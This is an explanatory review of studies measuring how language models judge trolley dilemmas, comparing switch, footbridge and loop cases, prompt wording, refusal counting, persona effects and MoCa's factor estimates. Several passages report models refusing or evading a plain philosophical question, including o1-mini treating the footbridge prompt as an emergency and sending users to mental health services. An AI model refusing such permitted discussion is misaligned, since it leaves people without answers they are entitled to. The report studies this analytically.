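Every model approved of the lever more often than the push, by between 30 and 97 percentage points. Misunderstanding does not explain the difference. Himmelreich checked the death counts and found that in only 0.3 percent of its replies GPT-4o wrote as if all six people would die.

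Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT becomes more utilitarian as it becomes more capable, because o1-mini approved of both acts far more often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini fits this conclusion poorly, because it is smaller than GPT-4o and doesn't reason before answering, yet it approved of pulling the lever 99 percent of the time.

### What refusals do to the gap

The approval rate treats refusing to answer the same as rejecting the push. In the replication, o3-mini approved of the push in 3.4 percent of its answers, rejected it in 8.1 percent, and refused to answer in almost all the rest. Among its clear answers, 3.4 ÷ (3.4 + 8.1), or 30 percent, were in favor. The gap between its approval rates for the switch and the push is 97 points if we count all answers and 70 if we count only the clear ones.

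The method of counting can change which model appears to distinguish the cases more. In the original study, the gap across all answers was 42 points for GPT-4o and 59 for o1-mini. Among clear answers, GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever 57 percent of the time and never approved of pushing, a gap of 57 points. o1-mini approved of pulling the lever every time and of pushing 67 percent of the time, a gap of 33 points.

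Refusals widen the gap for o3-mini and o1-mini, which refused to discuss the push far more often than the lever. They barely change it for o3, whose gap is 77 points across all answers and 78 among the clear ones. GPT-4o gave no clear answer to about half of the switch questions but answered nearly all of the footbridge questions clearly. The unclear answers lowered its approval rate for the lever and made the gap look smaller.

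Neither method of counting is right in general. Leaving out refusals assumes that the model would have answered those requests in the same proportions as the others. Counting them as decisions not to act, as *CORDA* does, assumes that a refusal expresses a moral choice, but many apparently do not. Pfeffer and colleagues attributed most refusals to OpenAI's restrictions on violent content. Himmelreich found that 28 of o1-mini's replies to the footbridge prompt in Pfeffer and colleagues' data treated it as a real emergency and directed the user to mental health services instead of judging the dilemma. None of its replies to the switch prompt did this.

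Sorting the replies also requires judgment. Many of GPT-4o's replies to the switch prompt opened with an apology for not being able to answer, then discussed the ethics at length. Himmelreich classed these as evasive, as the original study did, which gives a refusal rate of 13.7 percent. Counting every reply that opens with a refusal as a refusal raises the rate to 43.6 percent. The shares of yes and no answers are the same under both rules, so the choice affects the explanation of the gap but not its size.

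### Four ways to ask

Himmelreich then tested whether the results depended on the prompt. One new version reversed the answer options to "No or Yes". Another described the case in full instead of naming it, but kept the question "Should I?" A third named the case but asked "Is it morally permissible?" Each cell below shows the percentage of 100 answers in favor of pulling the lever, followed by the percentage in favor of pushing.

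| Model | Named, "Should I?" | Same, "No or Yes" | Described, "Should I?" | Named, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 → 0 | 14 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 99 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 → 7 | 88 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 → 2 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 71 | 100 → 53 |
| o3 | 86 → 5 | 94 → 6 | 94 → 43 | 97 → 9 |

The wording changed GPT-4o's answers only in the switch case. The model never approved of the push, but its approval of the lever rose from 14 percent to 99 or 100 percent when Himmelreich described the case or asked about permissibility. This widened the gap between the two cases from 14 points to as much as 100.

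Himmelreich's explanation is that "Should I?" sounds like a request for advice about killing someone and so triggers the model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that described the case also used "Should I?" and GPT-4o answered Yes all 100 times. Approval was nearly unanimous when the prompt either described the case or didn't ask for advice, so the lower approval seems to come from combining the bare name with a request for advice. Some of GPT-4o's evasive replies included a question about which version of the trolley problem the user meant, which a description makes unnecessary.

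Himmelreich also argues that GPT-4o's refusals hid an underlying approval of pulling the lever. Two further versions in the supplement give this mixed support. When the question was "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o evaded only 3 times in 100, but it answered No 59 times and Yes 38 times, so removing the refusals did not reveal a majority in favor. The other version used the question "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and spelled out what each answer meant. GPT-4o then chose "No, pull the lever" 55 times and "Yes, don't pull the lever" once, and evaded the question 44 times. Its verdict on the lever was nearly unanimous when the prompt described the case, the question was about permissibility, or the answer itself named the act. A bare Yes or No seems to be a poor measure of its judgment when the prompt only names the dilemma.

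The reasoning models show the reverse pattern. Their approval of the lever stayed between 86 and 100 percent, while their approval of the push varied greatly with the prompt. Describing the footbridge case raised o3-mini's approval of the push from 2 to 71 percent and o3's from 5 to 43 percent. This was partly because they refused less often, with o3-mini's refusals falling from 86 percent to zero and o3's from 55 to 30 percent. But fewer refusals can't account for the whole change. Only 2 of o3-mini's 14 clear answers to the original prompt favored the push, and o3's outright rejections of the push fell from 40 to 27 percent with the description.

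The description may have had this effect because it states that the person's body will stop the trolley and save the five, which makes the benefit more prominent. The name "Footbridge Dilemma" may also lead a model to repeat the usual verdict in the literature. Himmelreich's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Permission and advice

An act can be permissible without being advisable, so models should approve at least as often when asked "Is it morally permissible?" as when asked "Should I?" GPT-4o-mini fits this expectation by a wide margin. It approved of the push 7 percent of the time when asked whether to push, and 92 percent of the time when asked whether pushing is permissible. The gap between its approval rates in the switch and footbridge cases fell from 93 points to 8.

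However, GPT-4o-mini has a strong tendency to say yes to questions about the lever. After recommending the lever 100 times out of 100, it answered "Yes, don't pull the lever" 91 times out of 100 when Himmelreich reversed the question. This tendency can't fully explain the 92 percent, because the same model nearly always said no when asked whether to push. Himmelreich draws no firm conclusion about the figure, and this one result is weak evidence that a model judges the two cases similarly. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides such bias into several parts, including the effects of an answer's position and of the word itself.

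o3's approval of the push was 9 percent when the prompt named the case and asked whether pushing was permissible, and 43 percent when the prompt described the case and asked for advice. Himmelreich did not test a prompt that describes the case and asks about permissibility, so we don't know whether o3, given a description, would call the push permissible more often than it would advise it.

Reversing the order of the answers mattered less, changing each model's gap by at most 7 points. It mainly turned refusals to answer about the push into No answers, which rose from 12 to 46 percent for o3-mini and from 40 to 66 percent for o3, while the two models' Yes answers hardly changed. It also lowered GPT-4o-mini's approval of pulling the lever from 100 to 88 percent. When the prompt described the switch case, all four models approved at least 98 percent of the time even with the order reversed.

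### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich ran the main replication on March 5 and the test of wordings on March 14. Between those dates, GPT-4o's approval on the identical switch prompt fell from 30 to 14 percent. With 1,000 answers in one sample and 100 in the other, the difference is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The rate stayed between 30.0 and 30.4 percent in each quarter of the March 5 session, so the drop wasn't gradual.

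The cause is unknown. OpenAI's system reported the same model version on both days. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed a safety filter that operates outside the model, but can't rule out other changes to the way the company runs the model. Himmelreich did not record the code that OpenAI attaches to each reply to identify the system configuration. A change in that code would have been a useful clue.

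GPT-4o mainly changed by giving a clear verdict on the lever less often, and there is little evidence that it came to judge pulling the lever differently. It gave no clear verdict in 28 percent of its replies in the original study, 49 percent on March 5 and 69 percent on March 14. Among the clear answers, approval was 57, 59 and 45 percent, respectively. The last figure comes from only 31 answers, so the drop from 59 to 45 could be chance.

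The gap between the two cases fell from 30 points to 14 because GPT-4o's approval of the push was already close to zero. No other approval rate in the replication changed by more than about 5 points between the two dates. This kind of drift seems most serious when a prompt leaves a model close to refusing.

### Other models and other formats

In *Human Realignment*, a study of whether judges could rely on language models for advice, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave 41 dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini. Across all three models, 76.4 percent of answers favored turning the trolley and 21.0 percent favored pushing someone off the footbridge, a gap of 55 points. Engel et al. counted abstentions as decisions not to intervene. This matters mostly for GPT-3.5, because it abstained in 75 percent of its answers about the footbridge case.

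The paper's footbridge figures for GPT-4 are inconsistent with the reported total of 21.0 percent in favor of intervening. According to the text, GPT-4 abstained in 49.7 percent of its answers and declined to intervene in 44.0 percent, which would leave 6.3 percent in favor, or about 11 of its roughly 175 answers. The third model gave 3 answers in favor out of about 300, and o3-mini gave only about 25 answers, so the total in favor would be at most 3 + 11 + 25 = 39 out of 500, or 7.8 percent. If 44.0 percent is instead GPT-4's share in favor, and o3-mini approved every time, the total is 3 + 77 + 25 = 105, or exactly 21.0 percent, so the paper probably switched the labels for declining and intervening.

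On that reading, o3-mini had almost no gap in this study, whereas Himmelreich found gaps of 29 to 98 points for it. The wording may explain the difference. To make the dilemmas comparable, Engel and colleagues ended the footbridge story by saying that if the model pulls the lever, a man named Frank will shove the victim onto the track. The model therefore had to decide whether to make someone else push the victim, rather than whether to do the pushing, as in the standard case.

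Engel and colleagues also tested whether a moral instruction would remove the difference between the cases. When they told the models to save as many lives as possible, 99.7 percent of answers favored pulling the lever, but only 35.7 percent favored pushing the person. GPT-3.5 followed the instruction almost every time in the switch case and never in the footbridge case. When they told the models that human dignity forbids trading one life for others, GPT-4 still turned the trolley every time but never approved of the push, while o3-mini rejected both actions. Either instruction, applied consistently, should have produced the same answer in both cases. It often didn't, which suggests that the gap doesn't come only from a model's general willingness to sacrifice one person for several.

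*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude through their public websites and reports a choice for each model instead of an approval rate. Given the options of pushing a man, flipping a switch or doing nothing, both models chose the switch. In a separate yes-or-no question about the footbridge, both refused to push. When a model declined to answer, the researchers asked it again to pick an option, so the models might not have volunteered some of these verdicts. The human answers, taken from earlier studies of bilingual Iranians, were more divided. In the three-option dilemma, 27 percent chose the push and 34 percent the switch, while 36 percent accepted the push in the yes-or-no question.

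*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, the most recent comparison, covers models from five companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B all judged it permissible to pull the lever, but only Gemini 3 Flash judged it permissible to push a stranger off the bridge. The gap is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, but its size is uncertain because each verdict is the majority of only three answers. Even three matching answers would be weak evidence of how often a model approves, since a model that approves 37 percent of the time would give three approvals in about one of every 20 sets of three answers.

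*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* also tests more cleanly whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian, because it turned reasoning on and off in the same model. Pfeffer and colleagues compared two different models, which may have differed in many other aspects of their training. Across 100 moral scenarios, turning reasoning on or off changed between 1 and 9 percent of a model's verdicts, and the models showed no common shift toward utilitarian explanations. The higher approval of the push among OpenAI's reasoning models may therefore reflect their particular training as much as reasoning itself. The reasoning in this test was sometimes very short, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 tokens, or word fragments, of reasoning per answer, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639.

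All five models date from April 2026 or earlier. No published work appears to compare the switch and footbridge cases for any model released in the second half of 2026.

### Are the gaps larger than people's?

In the human studies above, the gap between the two cases was 30 points in Awad and colleagues' data and 78 in Hauser and colleagues'. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports a gap of 38 points. In that experiment, 65 percent of participants judged it appropriate to sacrifice one person in the switch case and 27 percent in the footbridge case, with no significant difference between younger and older adults. Many of the models' gaps are larger than all three, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both have the maximum gap of 100 points when the prompt describes the case.

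A survey's approval rate measures the share of people who hold a view, while a model's approval rate measures how consistently one system gives an answer. A person who accepts the lever and rejects the push has a gap of 100 points. If half of a population answers this way and the other half treats the cases alike, a survey will show a gap of 50 points. GPT-4o's 100-point gap therefore resembles the consistent answers of one such person, and doesn't show that the model treats the acts as more morally different than people do.

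Yes-or-no answers also don't show how confident a model is in its verdict. In the sample answers in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both permitted the lever and rejected the push. Both rejected the push with a confidence of 4 out of 5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 permitted the lever with a confidence of 3, while GPT-5.5 permitted it with 5.

Similarity to human percentages can be equally misleading. Pfeffer and colleagues noted that GPT-4o's divided answers about the lever looked like human survey results. The prompt seems to have caused the division, which disappeared when Himmelreich described the case or asked about permissibility. The direction of the gap is a more reliable comparison than its size, and it is the same for most of the models as for most people.

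### Why the gap doesn't identify a cause

The footbridge case involves both using the victim as a means and pushing him, so even if a model's answers to it and the switch case differ by 100 points, we can't tell which of the two explains the gap. GPT-4o's answers to these cases would be the same either way. The loop case would help to separate the two explanations, because it involves using the victim but not pushing him.

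The prompts also differ in other ways. In Himmelreich's descriptions, the one person in the switch case is tied to the side track, whereas the large person in the footbridge case is standing next to the user, free and out of danger. The footbridge prompt also asks about an assault that someone could carry out from any bridge, which may make it more likely to trigger behavior learned in safety training than a question about a railway lever.

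A model could also produce the gap from memory, because discussions of the two cases often report that most people would turn the trolley but wouldn't push the man. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* acknowledges that agreement on the classic cases may partly come from such discussions. Describing the dilemma without naming it doesn't solve this problem, because the story is still easy to recognize.

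A yes-or-no question would show no effect of personal force if a model already rejects every plan that uses a victim. Its approval is already zero, so adding a push can't lower it, even if the model would treat the push as making the act worse.

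## What do models say when the victim is used but not pushed?

The agent only pulls a lever in both the switch case and the loop case, but the loop case uses the victim as a means. Approval should therefore be lower in the loop case if a model's answers depend on whether the victim is used, whereas a model whose answers depend mainly on pushing should approve of both cases and show lower approval only in the footbridge case. In a 2025 study, three small models came closer to the second pattern. In a 2026 study of five much larger models, two rejected the loop case and three accepted it.

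### Three small models and 852 personas

In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues (2025) gave all three cases to Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. These openly available models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba are small for modern chatbots, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) each.

Every prompt told the model to answer as a person of a given age, nationality and gender, "with all the typical stereotypes of this persona". There were 852 personas, covering every combination of 71 ages, six nationalities and two genders. Each prompt was in English, French, German, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish, to match the persona's nationality. After describing the dilemma, it asked the model to reason as that persona and state a decision. A separate language model classified the replies as intervening or not intervening,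 with some human checking.

For comparison, Hatemo and colleagues used the Moral Machine answers that Awad and colleagues collected. They kept only people from six countries who took the survey in an official language of their country. This left about 30,600 people who had judged all three cases.

The paper gives approval rates for humans, but for each model it gives only the difference from the human rate. Each model's rate in the table is the sum of the two. In the loop case with American personas, for example, the human rate is 79.4 percent and Llama's difference is +19.2 percentage points, so Llama approved 98.6 percent of the time. Each cell gives the percent approval in the switch, loop and footbridge cases, in that order, and the last row is a simple average of the six rows above it.

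| Nationality | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 86.3 → 79.4 → 55.2 | 92.7 → 98.6 → 58.9 | 94.7 → 96.1 → 60.8 | 80.0 → 91.2 → 27.0 |
| Brazilian | 84.3 → 73.1 → 53.8 | 96.5 → 76.1 → 50.0 | 90.7 → 91.4 → 91.2 | 21.3 → 83.6 → 28.3 |
| French | 90.5 → 81.3 → 46.3 | 100.0 → 81.5 → 81.4 | 63.5 → 75.4 → 28.7 | 20.0 → 63.3 → 17.1 |
| German | 85.0 → 78.2 → 46.0 | 68.0 → 83.4 → 48.3 | 82.7 → 90.6 → 68.1 | 62.0 → 80.4 → 66.9 |
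| Russian | 81.0 → 76.3 → 42.6 | 91.7 → 92.8 → 57.4 | 98.0 → 95.3 → 73.7 | 69.4 → 84.4 → 46.8 |
| Spanish | 86.2 → 80.0 → 46.3 | 84.8 → 73.3 → 34.6 | 80.0 → 87.3 → 78.3 | 31.3 → 62.5 → 26.9 |
| Average | 85.6 → 78.1 → 48.4 | 89.0 → 84.3 → 55.1 | 84.9 → 89.4 → 66.8 | 47.3 → 77.6 → 35.5 |

This calculation would be wrong if the paper had misprinted a plus or minus sign, but that is unlikely for any of the large differences. The paper also reports each model's difference with the three cases combined, and those figures are within 2.4 points of the averages of the separate differences.

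### A clear drop at the push

Approval was lower in the footbridge case than in the loop case for all 18 pairs of model and nationality. The drop was at least 9 points in 16 of them. In the other two, Ministral with Brazilian personas and Llama with French ones, it was less than one point. On average, approval fell by 23 points for Ministral, 29 for Llama and 42 for Qwen, compared with 30 for people.

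People in all six countries approved of the loop case less than the switch case, by 5 to 11 points, but the models approved of the loop case more in 14 of the 18 pairs.

That count overstates how general the reversal is. Qwen's approval rose for every nationality, by between 11 and 62 points, but Llama's and Ministral's rose for some and fell for others. Their 12 changes average a fall of 0.1 points. Three of the rises are smaller than 2 points. If each persona answered once, each model's rate for one nationality comes from at most 142 answers, so differences that small could easily be chance.

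Llama's average rates fell from 89 to 84 to 55 percent, in the same order as people's. But its change from switch to loop ranged from a 20-point fall with Brazilian personas to a 15-point rise with German ones, so the average doesn't reflect a consistent response to the victim's role.

Together, the figures suggest that these models responded to the push and did not consistently object to using the victim. They are only weak evidence that a model prefers using a victim to killing one as a side effect, because that pattern comes mostly from Qwen.

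*CORDA* fits the first half of this reading. It tested ten open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and nine of them put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing total harm when the prompt gave no moral instructions. This result doesn't help with the second half, because pushing someone off a footbridge both inflicts direct personal harm and uses the victim.

Even the drop from loop to footbridge may not be entirely due to the push. A model might reject any method of putting a safe person in danger. The remote footbridge case would help test this.

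### Problems with the personas and prompts

The models were playing characters, so their answers may reflect what they associate with a nationality or gender more than how they judge the cases. The gender differences suggest that this happened. With the three cases combined, real women approved slightly more often than real men in five of the six countries, but Ministral approved more often as a man than as a woman for all six nationalities. As a Russian, it approved 96 percent of the time when playing a man and 81 percent when playing a woman. The rates for real Russians were 66 percent for men and 70 percent for women.

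Hatemo and colleagues describe nationality as the strongest influence on the models' choices, but the prompt's language also changed with the persona's nationality (a French persona always came with a French prompt), so the translation could be responsible instead. The clearest example is Qwen, which approved of the lever in the switch case 20 to 31 percent of the time in French, Portuguese and Spanish, but 62 to 80 percent in English, German and Russian. The low rates in the first three languages account for its largest rises in approval from switch to loop. In the other three, approval rose by 11 to 18 points.

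Such low approval in the switch case is unusual. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 27 lever dilemmas to larger models from six companies, including Alibaba's later Qwen 3. All of the models pulled the lever in the ordinary switch case. Qwen2.5 7B may have misinterpreted some of the translated prompts, or the automated judge may have misclassified its replies. Hatemo and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous language could have led to wrong classifications.

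Hatemo and colleagues present one sample prompt as the French version of the switch case, but its text describes a man on a bridge, which adds to the doubt about the French results. If they had used this text for both cases, the French switch figures would be meaningless. The error is probably confined to the printed example, because Ministral's approval rate was 64 percent in the French switch case and 29 percent in the French footbridge case, and Llama's rates differed too.

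The printed prompts also name the cases, as "the trolley problem" in English and the problem of the Fat Man in French. These names may lead the models to give familiar verdicts, and the models were probably trained on much less text about the loop case. Ding and colleagues criticize the study for its fixed templates and narrow range of moral situations.

The human and model figures are also not exactly comparable. The survey asked what a man in the picture should do, while the prompts asked the model what it would do itself. Most of the survey's participants were young, while the personas' ages were spread evenly from 18 to almost 90. These differences could shift the overall level of approval, but they are less likely to explain why people's approval fell from the switch case to the loop case when the models' usually didn't.

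### Larger models disagree about the loop

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* avoids the personas and the small models. It lists verdicts on a loop case from five models with reasoning turned off or, for Gemini 3 Flash, set to its minimum. Combined with the switch and footbridge verdicts, they form three patterns:

| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
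| DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-397B | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

DeepSeek and Qwen3.5, like most of the small models, changed their verdict only when the story involved a push. Claude and GPT-5.5 had already changed theirs in the loop case, where the rescue depends on the victim's body but the agent still uses a lever. This is the best available evidence that some models reject harm as a means even without personal force. It doesn't show that the push has no effect on Claude's and GPT-5.5's verdicts, because they had rejected the action before a push was involved.

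Claude and GPT-5.5 were stricter than most people here. Majorities in both of the large surveys described earlier approved of the loop case, as do many philosophers. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), which translates the doctrine into formal logic for use in machines, treats such cases as a difficulty for the doctrine. It points to the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which permits some acts that the older doctrine forbids because harm serves as a means. A model can therefore accept the loop case without having overlooked the victim's role.

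Each verdict rests on only three answers, but the models seem fairly consistent, since none gave mixed verdicts on more than 7 of the 100 scenarios in either reasoning mode. However, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 were run at temperature zero, so their three answers are little more informative than one.

The paper doesn't include the wording of its loop case, and a few words about the man, such as a remark on his weight or a reminder that his body will stop the trolley, could affect the verdict. It also doesn't list the loop verdicts with reasoning turned on. Across all 100 scenarios, reasoning changed only one of Claude's verdicts and six of GPT-5.5's, but contested cases like this one may be the most likely to change.

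### Why the man-in-front case is needed

Both studies compare the loop case with the ordinary switch case, which has a simpler track, takes less explaining and is more famous. Any of these differences could raise or lower approval.

The man-in-front case removes most of them, because it keeps the looping track and changes only what stops the trolley. If we write each case's name for its approval rate, the change from switch to loop has two parts:

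loop − switch = (man-in-front − switch) + (loop − man-in-front)

The first part comes from the different track and the longer story, since the death is a side effect in both cases. The second part comes from using the victim as a means.

Qwen2.5's approval with American personas rose from 80 percent in the switch case to 91 percent in the loop case. Suppose it would have approved of the man-in-front case 97 percent of the time. Then using the victim would have lowered approval, as it does in people, by 6 points here, after the new track and story had raised it by 17. If the man-in-front rate had been 85 percent instead, using the victim would have raised approval by 6 points. The published figures fit both possibilities, so even a clear rise from switch to loop can't rule out an objection to harm as a means.

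The same problem affects the verdicts of Claude and GPT-5.5. The models may have rejected the loop case because the man is used as a means, or because something else in the story made them more cautious. The first explanation would be much stronger if they accepted a man-in-front case with matching wording.

The concern is realistic, because Hauser and colleagues' participants approved of the man-in-front case 17 points less often than the switch case.

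### No published test of the pair

No published study appears to give a language model both the loop and man-in-front cases and report the two results. Such a study would most likely be found among attempts to repeat psychology experiments with models, since Hauser and colleagues' original study contained both cases. But Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with new participants, used only the other two cases from that study, the switch and the push, and the model versions of Many Labs 2 kept that selection.

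Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 Many Labs 2 studies on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. They couldn't analyze even the switch and the push in the trolley study, because the model gave the same answer almost every time and their planned statistic required some variation. Five other studies had the same problem. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) also draws on 14 studies from that project, and its trolley item again uses the switch and the push.

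Larger collections of dilemmas don't fill the gap. Ding and colleagues mostly vary what is at stake, with scenarios about bribes, lobsters and a priceless painting. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) labels 62 moral stories by whether the harm is a means or a side effect, but reports the average effect across stories instead of comparing the two kinds of harm.

A direct test would be simple to run. The two prompts should differ only in the sentences that explain what stops the trolley. Neither should name the dilemma or call the man a "heavy object", a phrase that may have distorted the early human results. Each prompt should be given in a fresh session.

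The researcher should also check that the model understands that the side track loops back. A model that misses this will treat the story as another switch case and approve for that reason. Nie and colleagues examined ten moral stories that models had judged differently from people. The small model text-curie-001 misstated the facts in three and Claude-v1 in two, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 made no such errors. Using Thomson's vanishing test, the researcher could ask whether the five would survive if no man were on the side track, preferably in a separate session so that the question doesn't draw attention to the victim's role before the model gives its verdict.

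A researcher would also need about 140 answers to each case to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like the one in Hauser and colleagues' data, between 72 and 56 percent. Detecting a gap between 85 and 80 percent would take about 900 answers to each case. The researcher should also ask for a rating, in case a model approves almost every time, as Llama did with American personas in the loop case.

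## Do models weigh pushing and using the victim separately?

Comparing a single pair of trolley stories can mislead if an incidental detail affects the answers. Another approach is to collect many dilemmas, record whether each involves pushing and whether the plan uses the victim, and estimate the average effect of each factor. Nie and colleagues did this in 2023 with a dataset called MoCa. Personal force lowered approval in two of the models they tested, as it does in people, but harm as a means did not clearly lower approval in any model tested.

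The newest model tested was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and Anthropic has withdrawn the version of Claude in the study. The results are therefore mainly of historical interest, but the problems with the method would also affect a similar study of current models.

### The stories and their labels

MoCa contains 62 moral stories from four earlier papers and a separate set of stories about causation. Each moral story ends with a yes-or-no question about whether the protagonist acted permissibly. Nie and colleagues collected answers to each story from 25 people in the United States and Britain. For 23 of the moral stories, more than 60 percent of people said yes. For 10, fewer than 40 percent did, and for the other 29, the share was between 40 and 60 percent.

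The labels cover five factors:

- whether the harm is a means or a side effect
- whether the agent uses personal force
- whether the victim would have died anyway
- whether the agent is among the people saved
- whether the agent acts on the source of the danger, such as a runaway train, or on the victim

Nie and colleagues took these labels from the original papers. Their own annotators only marked the passages that supported each label.

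The estimates for the two factors probably rest on about 48 stories, not 62. Most of the stories probably come from Christensen and colleagues, who published 46 dilemmas. In a side experiment, Nie and colleagues asked models to label 48 passages from the stories for force and 48 for means. The force passages were split evenly between the two labels, and 62.5 percent of the means passages had the more common label. Christensen's 46 dilemmas plus two more stories in which the harm is a means, one personal and one impersonal, would give exactly these shares.

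The force label is also broader than personal force as Greene and colleagues define it. Christensen and colleagues objected that a definition based on force from the agent's muscles seemed designed to preserve earlier results. They called a dilemma "personal" if the agent carries out the harm herself, and "impersonal" if she only starts a process that leads to it. Using a tool doesn't by itself make a dilemma impersonal, so shooting someone could count as personal.

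Christensen and colleagues' means label also depends partly on directness. In their Burning Building dilemma, the agent uses a victim's body to break through burning debris and free a trapped group, so the harm is a means. In their Iceberg dilemma, the agent pushes open a hatch to let air into part of a boat, and the falling hatch kills someone, so the harm is a side effect. They describe side-effect deaths as coming from an independent mechanism and not directly from the agent's action. But directness also distinguishes personal from impersonal dilemmas, which makes the two factors harder to separate.

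### How to calculate an average effect

Nie and colleagues used the average marginal component effect, a statistic from political science. It comes from conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles, such as descriptions of political candidates, that combine several attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. The average covers all combinations of the other attributes, weighted by how often they occur.

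In MoCa, each story takes the place of a profile, and a "yes" takes the place of a choice. To estimate the effect of using the victim as a means, we average the approval rates of the stories with that feature, then subtract the average for the stories without it:

effect = (sum of approval rates with the feature ÷ number of those stories) − (sum of approval rates without it ÷ number of those stories)

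Suppose three stories in which the victim is used as a means have approval rates of 30, 40 and 50 percent, and two stories in which the harm is a side effect have rates of 50 and 70 percent. The averages are 40 and 60 percent, so the estimated effect of using the victim as a means is −20 percentage points. An effect of zero would mean that the two averages are equal.

For the older models, Nie and colleagues used the probability of a "Yes" relative to a "No" as the approval rate. These probabilities weren't available for the chat models, so they took one answer per story from each model and counted it as 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for "not sure". They had first sampled ten answers to a few stories and found that the answers to each story were always the same.

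### What the models' answers showed

Only ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 approved less when the agent used personal force, as people do. Claude-v1 and the older OpenAI models did not. No model showed a clear preference for harm as a side effect over harm as a means.

Here, an effect is "clear" if its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. Nie and colleagues treated any other effect as inconclusive, so the models may have had a means effect that the study was too small to detect.

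A rough calculation shows how large an effect could go undetected. Suppose a chat model answers 30 means stories and 18 side-effect stories once each, and approves about half the time. The margin of error for the difference is then:

1.96 × √(0.25/30 + 0.25/18) ≈ 0.29

This margin is 29 percentage points in either direction. The largest gap between the loop and man-in-front cases in the human studies was about 16 points, so a model with the same average gap would usually produce an inconclusive result. The margin for personal force, with 24 stories on each side, is about 28 points.

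The human data have a similar problem. Nie and colleagues plot the estimates for people and models with their intervals but don't print the values. They say that people generally prefer harm as a side effect to harm as a means, but they don't give the size of this preference among their own participants. If the interval for those participants also includes zero, the study doesn't show that models and people differ in this respect.

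The results also don't show that personal force affected ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers more than the use of the victim did. One effect can be clear and the other unclear even when the two estimates are close. To show that one effect is larger, a researcher would have to estimate the difference between them and give an interval for it.

### Why a means effect might be missing

A model that gives nearly the same answer to every story can't show much of an effect for any factor. Nie and colleagues read some of the explanations that Claude-v1, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 gave for answers that differed from people's. The models often seemed to follow fixed principles regardless of the circumstances, and tended to oppose acting even when acting would save more people. This could have weakened the effects of both force and using the victim, although it evidently didn't remove the effect of force for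 ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The older models may also have failed to recognize when the harm was a means. In the labeling experiment, text-davinci-002 correctly identified force as personal or impersonal in 72.9 percent of passages, compared with 50 percent for always guessing the same label. It correctly identified harm as a means or a side effect only 57.9 percent of the time, below the 62.5 percent it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. The two smaller models also scored below 62.5 percent on means and side effects. A model that can't identify this distinction when asked directly probably won't apply it consistently in its moral judgments. But Nie and colleagues don't report this experiment for ChatGPT or GPT-4, so it doesn't explain why those models lacked a clear means effect.

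The models may also have been trained on the source papers. Those in the full dataset date from 1976 to 2021, before OpenAI and Anthropic released these chat models, and Christensen and colleagues published their dilemmas in six languages. Such training would probably have made the models' answers more humanlike, so this possibility casts more doubt on the force effect than on the missing means effect.

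### When pushing and using the victim go together

Subtracting one average from another isolates a factor only if the other factors are equally common on both sides. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains that the average marginal component effect compares two values of an attribute while keeping the distribution of the others the same. Researchers usually ensure this in a conjoint experiment by choosing the attributes at random, but the features of published dilemmas weren't chosen at random.

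Suppose a model approves 80 percent of the time when the agent pulls a lever and 40 percent when the agent pushes someone, whether or not the victim is used as a means. The table shows its approval rates, in percent, for two invented sets of four stories.

| | Balanced set | Linked set |
|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | Push, means: 40 | Push, means: 40 |
| Story 2 | Push, side effect: 40 | Push, means: 40 |
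| Story 3 | Lever, means: 80 | Lever, means: 80 |
| Story 4 | Lever, side effect: 80 | Lever, side effect: 80 |
| **Estimated effect of pushing** | −40 | −40 |
| **Estimated effect of using the victim** | 0 | −27 |

The balanced set measures the effect of each factor correctly. In the linked set, the three means stories average (40 + 40 + 80) ÷ 3 = 53 percent, and the only side-effect story has 80 percent. This 27-point difference comes entirely from the pushes, although it looks like an effect of using the victim.

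If force has the same effect in means and side-effect stories, the error is:

(share of means stories with a push − share of side-effect stories with a push) × effect of pushing

In the linked set, this is (2/3 − 0) × −40 = −27 points.

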